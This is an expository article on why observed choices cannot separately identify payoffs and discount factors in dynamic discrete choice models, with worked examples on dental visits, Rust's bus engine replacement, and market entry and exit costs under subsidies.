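# Non-identification of payoffs and discount factors in dynamic discrete choice models

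## The model and what it means for choices to identify a payoff

A dynamic discrete choice model describes a person or firm that repeatedly chooses one of a few options, where each choice affects the circumstances of the next. Economists have fitted such models since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) lists studies of fertility, occupational choice, patent renewal and machine replacement among the founding papers. The model explains the choices by two unobserved quantities, the chooser's payoff from each option in the present period and the weight the chooser puts on later periods.

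Rust (1994) pointed out that choices alone cannot separate payoffs from the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined the exact extent of the problem. Applied researchers usually get round it by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, but Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say this often lacks economic justification. Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an artificial agent's goals from its behaviour.

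### The chooser's problem

Suppose a patient chooses once a year between two actions, visiting the dentist for a check-up or skipping it. The state x is the part of the patient's situation that an observer can also see, which here is either sound teeth or bad teeth. The flow payoff u_a(x), called the reward in machine learning, is what the patient gets this year from action a in state x, leaving out the future. It covers the fee, the hour in the chair and any toothache. Flow payoffs can be any numbers, and Magnac and Thesmar do not require a better state to bring a higher payoff.

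The choice also affects the condition of the patient's teeth next year. Suppose that after a visit, the probability of sound teeth next year is 0.9 if they are sound now and 0.8 if they are bad. After a skipped visit, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. The matrix Q_a collects these transition probabilities for action a.

The discount factor β is the weight that the patient puts on next year's value relative to this year's. It is at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 0.9, a benefit five years away counts for 0.59 times as much as the same benefit now. At β = 0 the patient is myopic, meaning that only the current flow payoff matters. A myopic patient may know that skipping leads to decay but still gives next year's decay no weight.

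People in the same situation do not always make the same choice. In the model, this variation comes from taste shocks, which are random parts of the payoff, one for each action. The patient sees them before choosing, but the observer never does. Examples include a busy week or a colleague's story about a root canal. Because of these shocks, the observer sees a choice probability p_a(x), the share of times the patient takes action a in state x. Suppose the patient visits the dentist in 20% of the years that begin with sound teeth and in 40% of those that begin with bad teeth.

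The patient wants the largest expected sum of payoffs, shocks included, with each later year discounted by a further factor of β. Taken literally this means planning a lifetime of check-ups. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, cuts the problem down to one year at a time. The total value of an action is its flow payoff now, plus β times the expected value of the state in which the patient will start next year, on the understanding that the patient will choose well from then on. In symbols:

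v_a(x) = u_a(x) + β Σ_x′ Q_a(x′ | x) V(x′)

Here x′ stands for next year's state, and V is the value of a state before the patient sees that year's taste shocks:

V(x) = E[ max_a { v_a(x) + ε_a } ]

where ε_a is the shock to action a and E is the average over the shocks. V depends on the action values and the action values depend on V, but because β is below 1 exactly one solution satisfies both lines. The patient then takes whichever action has the highest v_a(x) + ε_a.

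### From choice probabilities to value differences

The patient visits when the value of visiting exceeds the value of skipping by more than the shocks pull the other way. How often that happens depends on how the shocks vary. Most applied work assumes that they are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a long right tail, and the attraction is largely algebraic. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution. So if d is the value of visiting minus the value of skipping, the probability of a visit is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), and the odds of a visit (its probability divided by the probability of skipping) are exp(d). Taking logarithms leaves d on its own. The same holds for any number of actions:

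ln p_a(x) − ln p_J(x) = v_a(x) − v_J(x)

The observer measures the other actions against a reference action, J, which here is skipping. The log odds of two actions equal the difference in their total values. For the patient with bad teeth, this difference is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. With sound teeth, it is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. Skipping has the higher total value in both states, by much more when the teeth are sound.

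These numbers are measured on a scale where the taste shocks have a standard deviation of about 1.28. Doubling every payoff and every shock would change no choice, so the analyst can set the scale to any convenient value. Economists call fixing an unknown at a chosen value a normalisation. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) counts a normalisation as free only if the quantities of interest would be the same without it. Fixing the scale is free in this sense when those quantities are choices. Another common normalisation sets the payoffs of the reference action to zero, but Abbring and Daljord warn that this can change predictions about new conditions.

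Log odds identify differences between the values of actions but not their levels. They also link the value of a state to the value of any one action in it. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write V(x) as the value of taking a given action today plus a correction, because that action is not always the best one. With mean-zero extreme value shocks, the correction for the reference action is −ln p_J(x). It is close to zero if the patient nearly always skips, and it grows as skipping becomes rarer.

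None of this depends on the logit form. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that for a given shock distribution the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible, so each set of probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of value differences. With two actions and shocks that can be of any size, making a visit slightly more valuable always changes the choice from skipping to visiting in a few more years. The visit probability therefore always rises with d, and the observer can recover d from it. If shocks were bounded, the observer could not always do this. A patient who never went to the dentist might dislike it by just more than the largest possible shock or by ten times as much, and the attendance record would show no visits in either case.

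The standard proof also assumes that the shocks are added to the payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) credits Kristensen, Nesheim and de Paula (2015) with showing that this assumption can be dropped, as long as the payoffs of all the actions can jointly take any values.

Most researchers at the time solved the chooser's whole problem backwards from the last period for every trial set of payoffs. Hotz and Miller used the inversion to skip that step by inferring values from observed choice frequencies. They applied the method to contraception among married couples in the 1975 National Fertility Survey. Later work on identification relies on the same result.

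### What the observer knows

The inversion relies on strong assumptions, starting with unlimited data on states and choices. Lewbel's framework is based on what unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, so it treats the choice probabilities as known without sampling error. In practice, the data usually cover many people for a few years each, and an analyst who pools them assumes that these people differ only in their states and passing shocks. Aguirregabiria and Mira describe how this assumption can fail in a model of young men's careers. Lasting differences in skill that the researcher cannot see keep people in the same occupation, and a researcher who ignores these differences will mistake their effect for a dislike of switching. An unobserved, lifelong fear of dentists would cause the same problem here.

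Another usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that this year's shocks do not carry over into next year's and affect next year's state only through the action taken. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's example, a worker decides each year whether to retire. The worker's shocks may include a spell of poor health only if it has no direct effect on health the year after, which excludes many illnesses.

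The observer must also know the transition probabilities. This requirement is the easiest to defend, because the observer can count which states follow each action in each state. The taste shocks give every action a positive probability in every state, so the observer can estimate all of Q_a.

The assumption that the chooser also knows these probabilities is harder to defend. Magnac and Thesmar assume perfect expectations, and call the assumption "quite a strong" one. They argue in its favour that, under conditional independence, people can learn the probabilities by watching others who were in the same situation and chose differently. But suppose our patient wrongly believes that a single skipped check-up ruins the teeth. The patient will go often, and an observer who assumes the patient's beliefs are correct will attribute the visits to patience or to an unusual liking for going to the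 dentist.

Finally, the observer knows the distribution of the taste shocks. Under the logistic curve, a 40% visit rate implied a value difference of −0.41. Under a normal curve with the same spread, it would imply −0.46, and a 20% rate would imply −1.53 instead of −1.39. The gaps are modest, but Magnac and Thesmar showed that data on choices and states cannot identify the distribution, so it has to come from outside the data.

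### Identification and counterfactuals

Given these assumptions, an explanation of the patient's behaviour consists of a flow payoff for each action in each state and a discount factor. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities for every action in every state of the observed setting. Magnac and Thesmar call a model identified when no two explanations are observationally equivalent. A single unknown, such as β, is identified if only one value of it would be compatible with unlimited data.

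Identification can fail partially. The identified set is the set of all values of an unknown that are compatible with the data and the assumptions. In Lewbel's example, a survey records only the share of their budgets that households spend on food. If that share averages 30%, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 70%. Asking more households about food will not narrow this range, but a different kind of data or a further assumption might.

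Analysts often care less about the payoffs than about a counterfactual, which is a prediction of choices or welfare under unobserved conditions. Aguirregabiria and Mira cite the example of Karlstrom, Palme and Svensson (2004), who used a model of retirement to simulate a three-year delay in benefits. Kalouptsidi and colleagues call a counterfactual identified when every explanation that fits the data predicts the same response. This is a weaker requirement than identifying the payoffs, because explanations with different payoffs may still predict the same response.

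How much they disagree depends on how an observed log odds breaks up. Putting the Bellman equation into the log odds formula gives

ln p_a(x) − ln p_J(x) = [u_a(x) − u_J(x)] + β Σ_x′ [Q_a(x′ | x) − Q_J(x′ | x)] V(x′)

The observer knows the left side. The right side is a difference in present payoff plus a difference in discounted future value. Predicting choices in an unchanged world doesn't require separating the two. *Single Agent Dynamics Part II*, lecture notes by Hitsch, points out that one could apparently fit the total values directly, as in a static model. But a total value depends on the payoffs, transition probabilities, discount factor and shock distribution. To predict what the patient would do if fluoride in the water slowed tooth decay, the analyst has to separate these components.

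Here are two ways to do so for the dental patient. The column for β = 0.9 assumes that starting a year with sound teeth is worth 2 units more than starting it with bad teeth. The model implies this difference if a skipped year with bad teeth is about 1.4 units worse than one with sound teeth.

| State | Log odds of a visit | Present + future, β = 0 | Present + future, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound teeth | −1.39 | −1.39 + 0 | −1.75 + 0.36 |
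| Bad teeth | −0.41 | −0.41 + 0 | −1.49 + 1.08 |

At β = 0, the patient goes more often with bad teeth because the dentist relieves the pain immediately. At β = 0.9, the patient dislikes the visit almost equally in both states, and goes more often with bad teeth because treatment greatly improves next year's teeth. Both accounts reproduce the 20% and 40% visit rates exactly. Fluoride would not change the myopic patient's visit rate in either state, but it would generally change the forward-looking patient's. The analyst wants to recover four flow payoffs and a discount factor, but the attendance record supplies only two log odds, each of which combines present payoffs with discounted future ones.

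## Bus engine replacement and the many payoffs that explain it

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for every bus, he either did routine maintenance on the engine or replaced it with a new or rebuilt one. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used these decisions to infer what Zurcher thought an ageing engine cost to run, and to test whether he took future costs into account. Economists still teach the model, and Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, calls it a founding application of empirical dynamic programming. Rust concluded that Zurcher looked ahead, but acknowledged in a footnote that this conclusion depended on an assumption about costs.

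### The replacement records

Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated his model on the 104 most recently bought, which provided 8,156 monthly observations and only 60 engine replacements. Across the whole fleet, engines lasted more than five years and 200,000 miles on average before Zurcher replaced them, but the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. A fixed rule such as "replace at 250,000 miles" could not produce that range, so Zurcher must have responded to factors missing from the records. The model represents these factors as taste shocks. Rust's examples include a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly and a month when every service bay is full.

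The observed state x is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. A bus that keeps its engine stays in the same bin in about 35% of months, moves up one bin in 64% and moves up two in the remaining 1%. Replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero. The flow payoffs are costs with a minus sign in front:

u_keep(x) = −c(x)

u_replace(x) = −RC − c(0)

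RC is the price of a replacement engine less the scrap value of the old one. The function c(x) is the expected cost of running an engine with mileage x for a month, including fuel, insurance, maintenance and the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers aboard. Rust had no data on breakdowns or running costs, so he had to infer c from the replacement decisions. Adding the same amount to c at every mileage would change no decision, so he set c(0) to zero. He also had to choose a shape for c. After trying several, he preferred costs that rise in proportion to mileage or to its square root.

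After trying and failing to estimate the discount factor β, Rust fixed it at 0.9999 a month, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of about 0.1%. Changing β to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit, because β and the replacement cost RC have similar effects on behaviour. A manager will put off replacing an engine if replacement is expensive or if he gives little weight to the future savings.

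### The test for myopia

For comparison, Rust estimated the same model with β = 0. A myopic manager replaces an engine only when the cost of running it this month, shocks included, exceeds the entire cost of replacing it. Rust judged the two versions by their log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to Zurcher's actual decisions. A value closer to zero means a better fit. Some of his results for all 104 buses together were as follows:

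| Assumed shape of c(x) | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 | Advantage of β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −300.250 | −306.641 | 6.391 |
| Square root | −299.314 | −302.703 | 3.389 |
| Quadratic | −297.939 | −299.328 | 1.389 |
| Cubic | −296.515 | −296.411 | −0.104 |
| Any function | −261.641 | −261.641 | 0 |

With linear costs, the log-likelihood of the forward-looking model is 6.4 higher than that of the myopic model. A standard likelihood-ratio test doubles this gap and compares the result with what chance would produce. On that basis, Rust wrote that the data "clearly reject" the myopic model.

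The evidence was weaker than this suggests, even assuming linear costs. Rust's own tests indicated that costs differed between the newer and older buses, so the pooled sample is a poor basis for the comparison. The p-value was 0.029 for the newer buses, but those buses also failed his test of conditional independence. The 37 older buses, bought in 1975, showed no strong sign of failing that test, and their p-value was 0.053. When Ferrall rebuilt the older buses' mileage data from the raw files, ten of the 4,292 monthly mileage changes differed, and the p-value rose to 0.078. The abstract filed with the replication data for *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* describes the p-values for all six of Rust's myopia tests as essentially the same as his.

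The last two rows of the table show a problem that a larger sample could not have removed, although it could have settled the p-values. With a cubic cost function, the model with a myopic manager fits slightly better than the one with a forward-looking manager. When Rust let c take any shape, the two models' fits were identical to three decimal places.

This is because the two managers respond differently to high mileage. If costs rise linearly with mileage, so do the myopic manager's log odds of replacing an engine, and by 450,000 miles he replaces over 20% of engines a month. The forward-looking manager's replacement rate levels off at about 7%. He will probably replace a very worn engine fairly soon anyway, so another 5,000 miles adds little to the future cost of keeping it. Zurcher's record happened to look more like the forward-looking manager's. But a myopic manager whose costs level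 off at high mileage would produce that pattern too. The test could favour one discount factor only because Rust had ruled out such costs in advance.

Rust acknowledged in his footnote that β cannot be inferred without prior knowledge of the payoff function. This did not trouble him much, because he thought that analysts often know something about β. If Zurcher were myopic, running costs would have to rise implausibly fast to explain his decisions. Using the actual replacement cost of $9,499 for the newer buses, Rust converted his forward-looking estimates into dollars and found that monthly costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles. The same conversion applied to his myopic estimates gives about $126. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 more per month to run than one with a fresh engine, which is most of the price of a new engine. Zurcher told Rust that maintenance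 costs rise very slowly with mileage.

This is a good argument against myopia, and probably a better one than the likelihood-ratio test. But it relies on what people at the garage know about money, so an analyst who had only the mileages and replacement dates could not make it.

Which account is right also matters, because Rust's two linear-cost models for the older buses predict the same number of replacements only at the actual price of parts, $4,343. The myopic manager's demand for engines responds much more strongly to price.

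### Four explanations of a two-state engine

A two-state example is small enough to show all the arithmetic. At the start of each month, the engine is either new or old. Keeping it leads to an old engine next month, and replacing it leads to a new one. The manager replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones. Replacing is the reference action J, and the analyst begins by setting its flow payoff to zero in both states.

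The log odds of keeping, rather than replacing, are

new engine: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

old engine: ln(0.50/0.50) = 0

These are differences in total value. To find the flow payoffs, the analyst must work out how much of each difference comes from the future. The value of a state is again the total value of the reference action plus the correction −ln p_J(x), which is −ln 0.10 = 2.30 for a new engine and −ln 0.50 = 0.69 for an old one. Replacing pays nothing now and always leads to a new engine, so its total value is βV(new) in both states. Therefore

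V(new) = βV(new) + 2.30

V(old) = βV(new) + 0.69

Subtracting the second line from the first gives V(new) − V(old) = ln 5, or 1.609, whatever the value of β. The manager who keeps an engine starts next month with an old one instead of a new one, and so gives up 1.609β in discounted future value. The log odds are the difference in flow payoffs minus this loss. Since replacing pays zero,

u_keep(x) = log odds of keeping in state x + 1.609β

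At β = 0, the payoffs from keeping the engine equal the log odds, 2.20 for a new engine and 0 for an old one. At β = 0.5, the analyst adds 0.80 to each, which gives 3.00 and 0.80. At β = 0.9, the analyst instead adds 1.45 to each, which gives 3.65 and 1.45.

Suppose that a dealer pays for old engines, so that replacing one brings a flow payoff of 1 instead of 0, while β stays at 0.9. The total value of replacing an old engine rises by 1, and so does V(old). V(new) is unchanged, so the advantage of starting a month with a new engine falls to 0.609, and the discounted loss from keeping falls to 0.9 × 0.609 = 0.55. The payoff of keeping a new engine is now 2.20 + 0.55 = 2.75. The payoff of keeping an old engine must also offset the dealer's payment, so it is 0 + 1 + 0.55 = 1.55.

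| Manager | β | Payoff of replacing (new, old) | Payoff of keeping (new, old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | 0, 0 | 2.20, 0 |
| Moderately patient | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 3.00, 0.80 |
| Patient | 0.9 | 0, 0 | 3.65, 1.45 |
| Patient, with trade-in | 0.9 | 0, 1 | 2.75, 1.55 |

We can check a row by running the model forwards. For the patient manager without a trade-in, V(new) = 2.303/(1 − 0.9) = 23.03, and V(old) = 0.9 × 23.03 + 0.69 = 21.42. Keeping a new engine is worth 3.65 + 0.9 × 21.42, or about 22.9, and replacing it is worth 0.9 × 23.03, or about 20.7. The difference is 2.2, so the manager keeps nine new engines in ten. For an old engine, both actions are worth about 20.7, so he replaces half of the old engines.

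All four managers replace 10% of new engines and 50% of old ones. Ten more years of records would give the analyst better estimates of those two percentages, but no way to tell the managers apart. Many other managers would also replace engines at these rates, because for any β from 0 to just under 1, and any payoffs for replacing a new and an old engine, the analyst can find payoffs for keeping them that produce the same percentages.

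### The general result

The calculation works for any number of actions and states. Rust (1994) stated the general result as Lemma 3.3 of *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*, and Magnac and Thesmar sharpened it in their Proposition 2. Once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks and the payoffs of the reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. Different choices for these give another set of payoffs that fits the data just as well.

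Their proof is constructive, so it gives a recipe for the payoffs. They wrote it for two periods and fixed the next-period value of the reference action, among other things. When the same problem repeats every period forever, as in the engine example, that value follows from the reference payoffs. With the usual extreme value shocks, the recipe starts from the data and any chosen β and u_J(x).

First, find the value of every state by solving

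V(x) = u_J(x) − ln p_J(x) + β Σ_x′ Q_J(x′ | x) V(x′)

Each state has one such equation and one unknown value. Because β is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. In the two-state engine, the equations were the two for V(new) and V(old).

Then compute the payoffs of every other action:

u_a(x) = u_J(x) + ln p_a(x) − ln p_J(x) − β Σ_x′ [Q_a(x′ | x) − Q_J(x′ | x)] V(x′)

A chooser with these payoffs would behave as observed. The second formula makes the difference in total value between action a and the reference action equal to the observed log odds. Given those differences, the expected value of the best action in state x is the total value of the reference action minus ln p_J(x), which is the right-hand side of the first equation. So V satisfies the Bellman equation, and the chooser's optimal behaviour reproduces every choice probability. This holds for any β and any u_J, so all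 the resulting explanations are observationally equivalent.

The recipe works for any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, even those of a manager who decides by rolling dice. Abbring and Daljord conclude that data on choices and states cannot falsify the unrestricted model. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the decision-maker plans ahead, or even optimises anything.

The model has more unknowns than the data can determine. With A actions and S states, there are A × S flow payoffs plus the discount factor. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data contain only (A − 1) × S independent log odds. The two-state engine, like the dental patient, has four payoffs and a discount factor but only two log odds. An engine with Rust's 90 mileage bins has 180 payoffs and a discount factor but only 90 log odds. Each additional bin would add two unknown payoffs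 but only one log odds. Fixing the reference payoffs in all 90 bins leaves 90 unknown payoffs, which the data can determine only for a given β.

This count excludes the shock distribution because it is a whole curve, not a single number. The analyst must fix it too, as in the dental patient example. Magnac and Thesmar add that the list would be longer if β or the shock distribution varied with the state.

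More elaborate models have the same problem. In a dynamic game, each firm's payoffs also depend on what its rivals do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* notes that the single-chooser model is a restricted case of such a game and uses the same type of data, so if the simpler model is not identified, neither is the game. Present bias, an extra discount on everything later than now, adds a second discount parameter. Theorem 1 of *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) restates the result for that case. Whatever values the analyst gives the two discount parameters, some set of payoffs will fit.

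### A myopic match for every forward-looking chooser

Magnac and Thesmar report that Manski (1993) had already proved one consequence of this result, that every forward-looking chooser is observationally equivalent to some myopic one. The myopic chooser's flow payoff from each action equals the forward-looking chooser's total value for that action minus the total value of the reference action. In the engine example, keeping a new engine is worth 2.20 more to the patient manager than replacing it, counting future payoffs. The equivalent myopic manager gets 2.20 from keeping it this month. Similarly, the dental patient who goes to the dentist to protect next year's teeth behaves the same as a myopic patient who goes for immediate relief.

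If an observer has no independent knowledge of what the chooser gets from each action, choices in one unchanging environment cannot show that the chooser cares about the future at all. The model places no limits on flow payoffs, and the myopic manager's payoffs are constructed from the log odds alone. Someone who knows what engines cost can still say with confidence that these payoffs actually reflect the patient manager's plans. Rust could reject a rise of $126 for every 5,000 miles because he had a fair idea of what monthly maintenance costs.

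An analyst also cannot conclude from observed choices that a chooser is myopic. By Proposition 2, even if the chooser really is myopic, there are payoffs that would lead a patient chooser to do exactly the same things.

### Why payoff differences are lost too

In a static model, where choices have no effect on the future, log odds identify the difference between the payoffs of two actions in each state. If replacing an old engine pays 1 more than the analyst thought, then keeping it must also pay 1 more. In a dynamic model, log odds do not identify the payoff difference, even when β is known. For example, the two patient managers both have β = 0.9, but their payoff differences are not the same. Without the trade-in, keeping an old engine pays 1.45 more than replacing it. With the trade-in, it pays only 0.55 more.

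The difference changes because the trade-in payment affects the value of keeping as well as replacing. A manager who keeps an engine will have an old one next month and may then sell it to the dealer, which raises the future value of keeping by 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. For an old engine, the payment raises the value of replacing by 1, so the value of keeping must also rise by 1 to leave the choice probability unchanged. The higher future value accounts for 0.90 of this, so the flow payoff of keeping needs to rise by only 0.10, from 1.45 to 1.55. For a new engine, the value of replacing does not change, so the flow payoff of keeping must fall by 0.90, from 3.65 to 2.75, to offset the higher future value.

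If keeping and replacing led to the same chances of each state next month, the future terms would cancel and the log odds would identify the payoff differences at any β. Rust pointed out that the static model is this special case. The analyst also recovers the correct payoff differences if the assumed reference payoff is wrong by the same amount in every state. If replacing costs the patient manager 5 whether the engine is new or old, the payoffs of keeping also fall by 5, to −1.35 and −3.55, and the differences do not change. The identification problem comes from not knowing how the payoff of the reference action varies from state to state.

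Magnac and Thesmar show in their Corollary 3 that, once β and the shock distribution are fixed, choices identify the difference in value between two plans. In the first plan, the chooser takes a given action now and the reference action next period, then chooses optimally. In the second, the chooser takes the reference action in both periods, then chooses optimally. They call this difference the current value of the given action.

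A manager with an old engine can keep it now and replace it next month, or replace it now and again next month. Both plans leave the manager with a new engine two months from now, so all later payoffs cancel in the comparison. Without the trade-in, the first plan gives 1.45 now and 0 next month, and the second gives 0 in both months. With the trade-in, the first plan is worth 1.55 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.45, and the second is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The first plan is therefore worth 1.45 more for both managers, although the difference between this month's payoffs from keeping and replacing is 1.45 without the trade-in and 0.55 with it.

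The use of this number is less clear. Few managers ever consider replacing an engine two months in a row. Abbring and Daljord object more generally that the comparison does not correspond to common sequences of economic choices. Corollary 3 also requires a value for β first. For the myopic manager, the current value of keeping an old engine is 0.

### Absorbing states and terminal dates

Magnac and Thesmar concluded that neither an irreversible decision nor a final date solves the identification problem. Many applied models include one or the other, and either seems to offer a fixed point from which to work backwards.

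An action leads to an absorbing state if the chooser has no further choices afterwards. Retirement is such an action if nobody returns to work. Taking it as the reference action simplifies the algebra, because the correction term is zero when no choices remain. An observer can check whether retired people ever go back to work, but can't learn from this how much a person enjoys being retired, in good health or in bad, so the analyst still has to assume those payoffs.

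Suppose the bus company has a terminal date. It will close at the end of December, and its engines will then be worthless. In December there is no future to consider, so the log odds of keeping an engine equal the difference between that month's flow payoffs and do not depend on the discount factor. In November, the log odds again combine a difference in flow payoffs with a discounted future. Magnac and Thesmar treat the date as part of the state, so the payoff of keeping an old engine may differ between November and December. Knowing the December payoffs therefore does not separate the two parts of the November log odds. To identify the payoffs, the analyst would need an assumption about the reference action in every month, not only the last.

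The terminal date would help if the analyst assumed that payoffs are the same in November and December. Any further change in behaviour between the two months would then have to come from differences in expected future payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar count stability over time as a form of exclusion restriction, and in this case the stability assumption would provide the identification.

### Whether setting the reference payoff to zero is harmless

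The usual defence of setting the reference payoff to zero is that choices depend only on comparisons between actions, so one action must serve as the baseline and its value makes no difference. Abbring and Daljord also make this assumption, for convenience, and agree that no data on choices and states could refute it.

This defence is correct for fitting the observed choices. The patient manager with the trade-in and the one without it behave identically, so an analyst who only wants to describe replacement rates under present conditions can use whichever is simpler. In a static model, the defence would also hold for predictions, but *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* stresses that it does not hold for them in a dynamic model.

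Setting the reference payoff to zero in every state fixes its level, which is arbitrary, as the example of the manager with a replacement cost of 5 showed. It also assumes that the payoff is the same in every state, which is a claim about the world. Rust made the same claim when he used a single replacement cost RC at every mileage. It may well be roughly true, but an engine with 350,000 miles on it could fetch less as scrap than one with 100,000, and we could not tell from Zurcher's decisions alone whether it did.

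The assumption can affect predictions of how managers will behave when conditions change. Suppose that a better lubricant gives a new engine an even chance of still counting as new after a month's use. Both managers replaced 50% of old engines before the change. With β at 0.9 and the other payoffs as in the table, the manager without the trade-in would now replace 64%, but the manager with it would replace only 56%. A fixed subsidy for every replacement, however, would change both managers' behaviour in exactly the same way.

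## Market entry and exit and the predictions that survive

The bus manager with a trade-in and the one without respond identically to a fixed replacement subsidy but differently to a better lubricant. An economist forecasting the effect of a policy needs to know beforehand whether the forecast depends on what they assume about payoffs. Much of the research on this question concerns firms that enter and leave markets, where policies often change costs that researchers can't observe.

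### Entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value

Suppose a hotel chain decides each year whether to operate in a small town. To open, it pays an entry cost for land, a building, furniture and permits. Each year it operates, it earns a variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with the number of guests) and pays a fixed cost for things like property tax and maintenance. When it leaves, it receives a scrap value from selling what it owns. If it stays out, it gets nothing. The state x consists of whether the chain operated last year and conditions in the town.

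Researchers can often work out the variable profit separately, from prices and quantities. The other three amounts have to come from the chain's decisions to enter, stay or leave. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, a working paper that a journal published in 2014, showed that these decisions cannot separate the three. Here are three sets of costs that a researcher could not tell apart, with β at 0.9:

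| | Original costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Fixed cost per year | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Total cost of a one-year stay | 5.60 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Total cost of a two-year stay | 7.04 | 7.04 | 7.04 |

The totals discount the scrap value, which arrives in the year after the last year of operation. The totals are the same in all three cases for a stay of any length, so a chain outside the town has the same reasons to enter. A chain already in the town is richer by 10 with the costs in the last column than with the original ones, whether it leaves now, leaves later or never leaves, so its decisions are the same too.

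Aguirregabiria and Suzuki proved that the data identify two combinations of the three costs in each set of market conditions. One, equal to 4 here, is the entry cost minus the scrap value. The other, equal to 5.6, is the fixed cost plus the entry cost, minus the discounted scrap value the firm expects next year. Researchers usually supply the missing equation by setting the scrap value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero instead.

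Either choice changes what the other estimates mean. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is only the part that the firm would not get back by selling up, and the estimated fixed cost also includes the loss from selling next year instead of this year. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost includes the present value of every fixed cost the firm would pay if it stayed forever. A town council that took 4 or 20 as the cost of opening a hotel would badly misjudge the size of a building grant.

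Data on competing hotels give the researcher extra predictions to test, because a chain's probability of entering depends on which rivals are present. But Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that such data still do not separate the entry cost, the scrap value and the fixed cost. It helps a little to assume that none of the three is negative or changes over time. In the example, the entry cost must then lie between 4 and 20, the scrap value between 0 and 16, and the fixed cost between 0 and 1.6. In industries where owners often sell whole firms, such as bulk shipping, sale prices can supply the missing information, provided the researcher assumes how buyers and sellers divide the gains from a sale.

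### An entry subsidy under three sets of costs

Kalouptsidi and colleagues constructed an example with known true costs to see how much error a wrong assumption causes. A firm faces high, medium or low demand and earns a variable profit of 13.5, 6 or 0.17 respectively. Its fixed cost is 5.5, its entry cost is 9, its scrap value is 10 and β is 0.95. Unlike the hotel, a firm that enters pays this year and begins to earn next year. The researchers solved the firm's problem and then estimated the costs twice from its exact choice probabilities, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero.

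| | True | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

Raising the scrap value by 1 makes entry worth 0.95 more, because the firm can leave next year at the earliest, so the estimated entry cost has to rise by 0.95 to keep the entry rate the same. For a firm already in the market, staying another year delays the extra 1 and so costs it 0.05. The estimated fixed cost has to fall by that amount to keep the exit rate the same. Reducing a fixed cost of 5.5 to zero therefore requires raising the scrap value by 110 and the entry cost by 104.5.

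Now suppose the government subsidises entry. It could pay each entrant 0.9, or it could pay 10% of the entry cost. As the true entry cost is 9, these are the same policy, and both make entry more common. They also make exit more common when demand is medium, since a firm that leaves can come back more cheaply. For the payment of 0.9, all three sets of costs predict exactly the true response. For the 10% subsidy, the predictions are these:

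| | No subsidy | True effect | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive firm enters, medium demand | 87.5% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Inactive firm enters, low demand | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Active firm stays, medium demand | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in value to an inactive firm, low demand | – | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero gets the direction of the effect wrong. The estimated entry cost is −0.5, so entrants receive 0.5, and a 10% cut takes 0.05 away from them. A researcher who sets the fixed cost to zero estimates an entry cost of 113.5, so a 10% cut gives entrants 11.35, which is more than the entire true entry cost. In this prediction, firms enter at almost every opportunity, exit the next year to collect the scrap value unless demand is high, and then enter again.

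The wrong sign arises because, unusually, a firm in this example can buy in for 9 and sell out for 10 a year later, making a profit of 0.5 in present value. If the scrap value is assumed to be zero, only a negative entry cost can explain the resulting rush to enter. If the true scrap value were 5, the estimated entry cost would be 4.25. The model would then predict the right direction but a subsidy less than half its true size, which is still a serious error and could not be detected from the entry and exit data.

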